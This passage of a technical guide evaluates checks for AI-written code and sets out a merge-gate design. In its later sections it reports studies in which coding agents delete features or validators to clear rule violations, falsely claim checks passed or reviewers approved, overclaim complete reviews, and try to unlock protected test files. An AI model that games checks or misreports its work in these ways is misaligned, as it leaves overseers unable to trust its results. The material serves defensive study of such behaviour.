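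More computing power would not help, since even a language model or a person who saw only the function could not tell the two apart. Reading the class name helps here, but it would not in a company that keeps all its administrators in a separate system, because there the function in `StaffAccount` would be finished too.

A written contract can supply some of the missing information. It states what a function must do in a form that a tool can check:

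```text
is_approved(user, amount) must be False
    whenever user is a clerk and amount > 500
```

A tool can now call `is_approved` with a clerk and 501, and the placeholder fails. The tool doesn't need to infer the task's requirements, because whoever wrote the contract already specified them.

*AI wrote the PR. How do you know it actually works?* describes Kinnard's own tool, Swarm Orchestrator, which works this way. It turns a goal in ordinary language into a list of obligations and accepts a patch only if it meets all of them. The obligations can require that the build and tests succeed, that a named function has the right parameters, or that a property holds. But a contract covers only what someone put into it. Kinnard's example contract in *Catching the shortcuts AI coding agents take to look done* has two obligations, a successful build and passing tests, and the original refund change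 could meet both.

Project rules, such as "every new command needs a test", apply to many tasks. General-purpose tools cannot check these rules unless someone configures them to. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), nine free analysers with their standard settings found only 8 of the 31 planted violations. Project rules help less with a requirement that appears in only one task, such as the limit of 500.

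### Behaviour that leaves no line to match

A static rule can't match a ledger entry that is missing, just as the mutation tools couldn't change it. Kinnard says security scanners overlook deleted tests for a similar reason, since they look for dangerous code and a deleted test is missing code. But a rule can find a deleted test because the diff shows the removed lines, whereas the ledger entry was in neither the old version nor the new one, so the diff doesn't show it.

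A rule can instead look for something that should be present and raise an alarm if it is absent. The difficulty is knowing what to expect. Earlier examples used a function's name or an unread parameter. Neighbouring code is another possible source, and Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, use it to look for missing login checks. A route is an address in a web application together with the code that answers it, and a guard is a check that a request must pass first. Their rule works as follows:

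1. Group the routes by subject, so that everything under `/refunds` belongs together.
2. Leave out groups that are meant to be public, such as documentation, and groups with fewer than four routes.
3. Find the most common guard in each remaining group.
4. If at least 90% of the group has that guard, flag any route that can change data and lacks it.

The rule found nothing in 336 changes written by models or in 43 real projects. Mothukuri and Parizi suggest that most of the projects apply their login check once for the whole application, which leaves no differences between routes.

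The 90% threshold is probably another reason. In a group of four routes, one unguarded route leaves 75% with the guard, so the rule does not flag it. The rule can flag a single unguarded route only if the group has at least ten routes. A lower threshold would catch more omissions, but it would also flag more routes that are open on purpose.

Comparing a function with neighbouring code also fails if that code has the same fault. If no part of the shop writes to the ledger, `refund` looks normal.

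### Faults that the usual tools miss

Mothukuri and Parizi mainly set out to measure how many faults escape the tools developers already use. They took 60 tasks from ten open-source projects in Python and TypeScript and had two models write the code. The prompts ranged from the task description alone to the description plus the most relevant files. This produced 336 changes, 192 by GPT-4o and 144 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and each change was a single answer rather than the work of an agent that could run and repair the code.

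The researchers looked for structural failures, in which code is valid on its own but does not fit the rest of the project. They compared their detectors with type checkers, the projects' tests, security scanners and searches for text patterns.

| Structural failure | Example | Found by their detectors | Also found by the usual tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing result, file or field | A function promises a value, but one path through it returns nothing | 29 | 2 |
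| Mismatch between files | One file supplies `user_name` and another reads `username` | 18 | 0 |
| Undeclared setting | The code reads a setting that no project file declares | 12 | 0 |
| Unknown package | The code imports a package that the project does not list | 3 | 0 |
| Mismatched internal call | The code calls an internal function that does not exist in that form | 3 | 0 |
| Unresolved name | The code imports a name that no module defines | 2 | 0 |

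The usual tools missed 65 of the 67 failures (97%). Type checkers found the other two.

This is evidence against relying on the usual tools, but not against static rules in general, because static rules found all 67 faults. The researchers' detectors compare files with each other, which most tools do not. The count excludes faults that no static rule can detect, so 97% is not the share of all faults that the usual tools miss.

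The count is also uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of the 67 failures by hand, all in the four smallest categories, and confirmed them. For the other 47, they adjusted the detectors until they had removed the false-alarm patterns they noticed. If some of the 47 are false alarms, the usual tools were correct not to flag them.

Tasks that cut across several parts of a project produced about 45 failures per 100 changes, compared with 16 for single-file tasks. (The paper presents these figures as the share of changes with a failure, but they match the total of 67 failures only if they are failures per change.) A rule that checks one function or file at a time therefore has the least information where these failures are most common. The two models also failed in different ways, with GPT-4o producing all 18 mismatches between files and Claude producing 22 of the 29 failures in the largest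 category. A set of rules that works well for one model may therefore miss many of another's failures.

The researchers then ran their detectors on 43 published projects that AI tools had written entirely or mostly. They report 1,152 failures in 35 of the projects but do not report checking these findings by hand. The largest group, 474 failures, concerned packages. For Python, the detector treats a package's name in the code as its name in the public registry, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sometimes differ. Code that uses PyYAML, for example, imports it as `yaml`.

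Some of the 148 alarms about settings may be wrong too. One web application reads four settings that no file in the published project declares, including the address and keys of its database. Mothukuri and Parizi conclude that these settings will be undefined when the program runs. But developers often keep such settings in an unpublished file or on the server because some are secret. A rule that checks only the published files cannot distinguish a forgotten setting from a private one.

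### Swarm Orchestrator's measurements

Besides checking contracts, Swarm Orchestrator runs 11 checks on pull request diffs to find shortcuts such as removed assertions, ignored errors and mocks of modules that do not exist. On two merged pull requests at Cloudflare, it reported a renamed function that two callers still called by its old name, and an error handler that discarded every error. Two common scanners, Semgrep and ESLint, reported neither. Both faults are visible in the text of the code, so these are further cases where the usual tools lacked a suitable rule.

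To measure recall, Kinnard hid one known fault in each of 300 real pull requests. The release notes for version 11.1, which appear in devops-actions' *Falsifying Swarm Orchestrator* (2026), give these results:

- The tool found 253 of the 300 planted faults (84%). An earlier version had found 210 (70%).
- It raised 0.11 false alarms per pull request in a trial on real ones.
- An optional mode that runs the code produced about 3.4 findings per clean pull request.

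Kinnard maintains the tool and published all these figures himself. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements independently.

Two of the twelve kinds of planted fault are relevant to the arguments above. In one, called "goal-not-fixed", the change does not achieve its stated goal. The other involves altered mocks. According to the release notes, none of the tool's text or syntax rules look for these faults, and the tool found none of the 50 examples until Kinnard added a model judge, which found 20. The tool has no rules for these faults because Kinnard thinks they have no recognisable form, so the initial score of zero does not prove that no rule could catch one. The judge missed the other 30 even though it had more information to use than a pattern-matching rule does.

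The figure of 0.11 represents two false alarms in only 18 pull requests. The 3.4 findings from running the code are harder to interpret. This mode makes mutants of the changed lines, looks for changed lines that no test runs, and repeats the steps that triggered a reported bug. A finding can be accurate even if the pull request is sound, for example when correct code has weak tests. In one pull request to trpc, a TypeScript library, eight surviving mutants were on lines that a later emergency fix changed.

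By default, Swarm Orchestrator only comments on a pull request. Kinnard does not let the structural checks block a merge by themselves, because they raise too many false alarms. The release notes set a minimum precision of 0.90 for a check that blocks merges, and no check has reached it. Kinnard also thinks there is too little evidence for the checks that run code to justify automatic rejection.

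A check can fall short of this standard because it makes too many errors or because there is too little data. According to the notes for version 10.4, also reposted by devops-actions, the tool compares the minimum with the lower end of a statistical interval around the measured precision. With a standard 95% interval, a check would need at least 35 reviewed alarms, all of them correct, to pass. Confirmed faults in real pull requests are scarce, so even a very good check could take a long time to qualify.

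### When most changes are sound

As the calculation for reward hacking showed, most of a check's alarms can be false when faults are rare. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and uses a check with Swarm Orchestrator's published figures. If each finding counts as one alarm, the result is:

```text
true alarms  =  50 × 0.84  =  42
false alarms = 950 × 0.11  =  about 105

precision = 42 / (42 + 105) = about 29%
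```

About seven in ten alarms would be false. The share of faulty changes has a large effect on the result, and so does the rate of false alarms:

| Faulty changes in 1,000 | False alarms per sound change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 8 | 109 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 42 | 105 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.11 | 168 | 88 | 66% |
| 50 | 0.74 | 42 | 703 | 6% |

The last row uses a rate from version 10.4, which produced 145 findings on 195 pull requests labelled clean. That version is older, but its sample is more than ten times as large as the one in the trial that gave 0.11.

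Two false alarms in 18 pull requests are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.40. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, precision could therefore be as low as 10% or as high as 77%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the check could raise at most one false alarm per 200 sound changes.

A precision of 29% may be good enough for a tool that only comments. A reviewer who followed up every alarm would look at no more than 147 of the 1,000 changes and could find 42 of the 50 faulty ones. If the same check blocked merges, it could hold up about 100 sound changes.

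### Planted faults and real ones

The calculation assumes that the check would find 84% of real faults. Researchers and toolmakers plant faults because recall is hard to measure without knowing how many faults there are. A team that uses a check in its daily work learns which alarms reviewers accept or reject, but DoorDash, the delivery company, points out that these decisions give no information about the faults the check missed.

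Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. If the same person writes the rules and chooses the faults, both will reflect that person's idea of what a fault looks like. A planted fault is also a self-contained edit, while a real one may be spread over several files and mixed with sound code.

Recall also depends on the mix of faults. If the 253 faults that Swarm Orchestrator found include the judge's 20, it found only 40% of the two kinds that its rules do not cover, and 233 of the other 250 faults (93%). Those two kinds made up a sixth of the faults in the test. If they made up half of the faults in real pull requests, recall would be about 67%, even if the tool did as well on each kind as it did in the test.

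In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. It was nearly perfect on planted faults of the same kind as those in its training data. On real faults from GitHub, recall fell by 56% and precision by 7%. When the researchers also added a realistic amount of correct code, precision dropped to 3%.

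That detector learned from planted faults, so it may have picked up traits that only planted faults have. A fixed rule is not trained on examples, so its recall may not fall as far. The drop to 3% is more relevant to fixed rules, because any check raises more false alarms when there is more sound code to examine. The researchers improved their detector by training it again on a few real faults among a large amount of sound code.

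The evidence for Swarm Orchestrator on real pull requests is weak. Version 10.4 had a recall of 30% and a precision of 9% on 205 of them. Only ten were labelled "broken", so it caught three and raised about 30 false alarms. But a model assigned the labels, and no person checked them. When a model judge reviewed the ten, it rejected all ten claims of a fault. Either the labels or the judge was wrong, so these figures do not establish the tool's real recall.

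Kinnard reports a much better result on 72 pull requests known to be bad. The tool flagged 67 of them, while Semgrep and ESLint together produced one finding. Kinnard does not show how many of the 67 flags identified the actual fault. A check that flags most pull requests, good or bad, would also score well on this set. The tool's summary lists only four confirmed faults in real pull requests.

### What maintainers reject

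A test suite is also a set of fixed rules, and METR (2026) examined how much it misses. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models, released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a model or a person.

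METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their score on the benchmark's tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

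The faults this reference covers do not account for the whole gap. Maintainers rejected some patches because the changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests had not caught this. They rejected others for being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The review differed from ordinary practice in ways that could raise or lower the models' results. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a developer normally revises a patch after the first review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompts could solve many of the remaining problems. Newer models may also do better.

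## How agents respond to checks, and how to build a gate

A check can become less reliable once a coding agent sees its warnings. Suppose the agent in the refund example is warned that `refund` never reads its `ledger` parameter. It can write the missing ledger entry or delete the parameter from the function and the test. Either edit clears the warning, but after the deletion nothing in the function mentions the ledger, so the fault is harder to find.

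### Repairing the fault or removing the alarm

Wynter measured how often agents do each. The study planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects and left five other pull requests correct. One violation, for example, was a new command without the test that the project requires. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1) worked on every pull request in Claude Code, five times in each of three setups:

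- The agent worked alone. Its instructions were to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems the change had introduced.
- The agent received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. The checker also reported if the agent had deleted a file that the pull request added. If any findings remained, the agent could try once more.
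- The agent received the same findings, but with the deletion check turned off.

A run counted as repaired only if no planted violation remained, the code compiled and the feature was still there. It counted as a removal if the violations were gone because the agent had undone part of the change, usually by deleting a new file.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs repaired** | | | |
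| Alone | 26% | 46% | 45% |
| With findings | 69% | 90% | 93% |
| With findings, deletion check off | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| **Removals in 125 runs** | | | |
| Alone | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| With findings | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| With findings, deletion check off | 19 | 29 | 17 |

Fable, the largest model, removed the feature most often when it worked alone. Deleting a new file literally satisfies the instruction to fix any problems in it. Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45% if removing the violations had been the only criterion.

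Telling agents where the violations were did little to prevent removals. Without the deletion check, Sonnet removed the feature almost as often as it did when working alone, and Haiku removed it more often. With the check on, agents mostly rewrote the code instead. Fable's repair rate rose from 85% to 93%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance, partly because some of its rewrites did not compile.

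Agents could also pass the deletion check without keeping the feature. In 21 Python runs across all the setups, the agent kept the new file but deleted a validator, which is code that checks incoming data. The validator needed an import that broke a project rule. The check detected only missing or emptied files, so it missed these deletions.

### What the improvement depends on

CodeAssure, which Wynter's company sells, found all 31 planted violations, compared with 8 for the nine free tools. Its configuration included the types of rule that the study had chosen to violate. As Wynter acknowledges, this shows the value of giving a checker a project's rules, and a checker with fewer of them would help less.

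The repairs show the same pattern. When the code itself revealed the fault, agents working alone repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs. When the fault broke an architectural rule, such as which part of the project may import which, they repaired it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model. Findings raised this to between 35 and 45. (These counts do not require the code to compile.)

The agents could not compile code or run tests, which probably explains some of the failed repairs. Nobody ran the projects' tests afterwards, so a repair that compiled may still behave incorrectly. The agents with findings also had different instructions and a possible second attempt, so the findings may not explain all of the improvement.

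A checker that reports only some of the problems can lead an agent to miss the rest. One pull request added a required parameter to a function but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call. Without the checker's report, it had fixed all four calls in every run.

Agents asked to look for further problems often edit code that is already correct. On the five correct pull requests, the agents working alone edited code in 16 of 25 runs with Haiku and all 25 with Sonnet. Fable edited code in 20 runs and removed the feature in the other five. The agents given the checker's findings changed nothing, because their only task was to fix those findings and there were none. A gate can have the agent list related problems without editing the code, and let a person choose which ones to fix.

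### Gates that check nothing, or the wrong thing

A gate can fail even when the agent does nothing to defeat it. Nishio's *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate* describes a case at GitAuto, a company that uses an agent to improve tests. Its system had rated a test file as weak and told the agent to strengthen it. The tests ran every line of a function that always returns an object, but they checked only that the result existed. The agent replied that there was nothing to improve and made no changes, and the gate passed this result.

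The gate checked the changed files for style errors, type errors and failing tests. No files had changed, so it found no errors and passed the task. GitAuto now rejects the first attempt with no changes but accepts the second, because the original rating may have been wrong. An agent can therefore pass by submitting no changes twice. Sending the second empty attempt to a person would prevent this.

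In *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Chen and Cheng (2026) report other failures from a project in which agents repeatedly rebuilt a program for managing software teams. The project began with written instructions and sample code, but the agents kept breaking the same rules. Chen and Cheng then added automatic checks one at a time and eventually had 28 that could block a change.

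An audit of these checks showed that some scripts still enforced conventions the team had retired. An agent that followed the new convention could fail such a check, and changing the code to pass would bring the old convention back. Other checks passed because the set of files they scanned had shrunk without anyone noticing.

Chen and Cheng now test every check on one example that should pass and one that should fail, and confirm that it reaches the files it is supposed to scan. If a check cannot run, they record it as skipped. They accept a rebuild only when every blocking check has run and passed. When a check rejects correct code, they repair the check. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from their own project, without a comparison group.

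### Why an agent's report is not evidence

An agent's statement that a check passed cannot replace the result of the check. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.

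A gate should therefore run each command itself, keep the full output and record which version of the code it tested. It should also get approvals directly from the reviewer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In some cases in the study, agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. Shafique and colleagues saw agents justify skipping features by saying that someone had waived them, although nobody had.

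Using a second agent as the reviewer does not solve the problem, because its report can be wrong too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They gave agents based on 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a decision on whether a payment service was ready for release. All the files for each task fit in the model's context window.

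The researchers used the agents' tool records to determine which files they had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

- 52.8% claimed that the review was complete.
- 27.5% did not mention the gap.
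- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

The first two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, after rounding. Their share ranges from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The unread files mattered because the researchers had planted defects in them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The two groups had different mixes of easier and harder tasks, so unread files may not explain the whole difference. Still, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

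In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to divide the work among other agents, called subagents. More reviews covered every file, but between 83% and 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still hid the gap.

These rates should not be applied to ordinary code reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and a model judge classified what the reports claimed. The study still shows that an approval does not prove the reviewer opened the code. A gate can compare the reviewer's tool record with the list of changed files and repeat the review for any file missing from the record.

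Reading the files does not guarantee a correct review either. In Shafique and colleagues' project, one audit of `grep`, a text search program, wrongly reported that it should reject a negative limit on the number of results. An agent made the change, and the next audit reversed it. Their version of `make` had passed more than 20 audits even though it was incomplete.

### The order of checks

A gate should first confirm that there is something to check and that the agent has not altered the checks, because every later result depends on both. It can then generally run the checks that take the least time and compute before the more demanding ones. A blocking result prevents the change from being merged until the agent fixes it or a person overrules the gate, while an advisory result goes to the reviewer as a warning.

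| Step | What should block | What should advise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that a relevant change exists | An empty change, or one that leaves the reported problem in place | A claim that no change is needed |
| 2. Protect rules and tests | An edit to the gate's own files | An edit to an existing test |
| 3. Run static rules on the diff | A violation of a rule that has proved reliable in this project | Any other alarm |
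| 4. Run tests in a clean environment | A failed build or test, or a check that did not run | |
| 5. Mutate the changed lines | | Surviving mutants |
| 6. Run held-out tests | A failed test | |
| 7. Ask a judge or person | A person's rejection | A model judge's findings |

In step 1, the gate should rerun the check that led to the task. If the task was to strengthen a weak test, the gate rates that test again, even if the agent changed nothing.

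In step 2, the gate uses its own copies of the rules and existing tests, stored where the agent cannot change them. Read-only files in the agent's workspace are not enough, because Lim and Neo found that models often try to unlock them. If the task requires changing an existing test, a person should approve the new version before the gate uses it.

Most static rules should start as advisory, because a rule with even a modest false-alarm rate can block more sound changes than faulty ones. Chen and Cheng let a check block changes only after it has raised no false alarms that they know of. When an agent returns a repaired version, the gate should also compare it with the previous one and report any file, function or validation that has disappeared. The agent should restore whatever is missing unless a person agrees that it was unnecessary.

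A clean environment for step 4 is a fresh copy of the project with only its declared dependencies. It prevents a test from passing because of a file or setting left over from the agent's session. The gate should also confirm that the expected number of tests ran, because a run with no tests has no failures and could otherwise pass.

Surviving mutants should not block a change, since some of them don't call for a better test. Mutation testing should run before the held-out tests, even though it often takes longer. Each held-out result gives the agent information about tests it is not supposed to see, so the gate should run those tests as few times as possible. When a held-out test fails, the gate can report which requirement the change broke without showing the test's inputs. A person should be able to overrule the result, because held-out tests can be wrong.

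The model judge runs last among the automatic checks because each use costs money. GitAuto runs its model evaluation only after the other checks pass, so it does not pay to evaluate code that the agent will have to rewrite. The judge should receive the task, the diff and all the earlier warnings. A person then decides which of its findings the agent should act on.

After any repair, the gate should start again from step 1, since a repair can break code that worked before. Chen and Cheng stop the process and call in a person if three rounds in a row fail to reduce the number of violations. They also return the violations from each group of checks together, because running the checks takes few resources and every round of repairs requires the agent to rewrite code.

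### The refund change in the gate

The refund change, as the agent first delivered it, gives these results:

| Step | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevant change | It contains new production code and a test | Passes |
| 2. Rules and tests | The agent has not edited any protected files | Passes |
| 3. Static rules | `is_approved` returns a constant, four parameters are unread, the assertion is weak and `invoices.py` is unrelated | Advises |
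| 4. Clean test run | The one test passes | Passes |
| 5. Mutants | Two of the five survive | Advises |
| 6. Held-out tests | A clerk can refund 900, and the ledger receives no entry | Blocks |

Only the held-out tests stop the change, and someone had to write them from the task. Without them, the change would reach the reviewer with a passing test and a list of warnings.

Suppose the gate tells the agent which two requirements failed, and the agent returns this version:

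```python
def is_approved(user, amount):
    return amount <= 500 or user["role"] == "manager"

def refund(order_id, amount, user, ledger):
    if not is_approved(user, amount):
        raise PermissionError
    ledger.write(order_id, amount)
    return {"status": "refunded"}
```

The approval check and the ledger entry now work, and all three held-out tests pass. The warnings about the constant and the unread parameters are gone. The agent has not strengthened its own test, so step 5 reports that a mutant with the ledger line removed survives. The warning about `invoices.py` remains.

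The customer still receives no money. None of the automatic checks in the first six steps detects this, because no rule or test covers payment. In step 7, a model judge or person can find the fault by reading the words "Add refunds" and looking for the line that returns the money. The reviewer should reject the change, ask for a stronger test and refer the edit to `invoices.py` to the team that maintains it.

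Chen and Cheng require a response to every fault that gets past their automatic checks. The team must either improve the checks or record why the checks can't cover that kind of fault and who or what will look for it instead. Here the developer can add a held-out test that uses a mock payment service and asserts that the service receives exactly one refund of 40 for order A1. The next version will then fail at step 6 if it still issues no refund.
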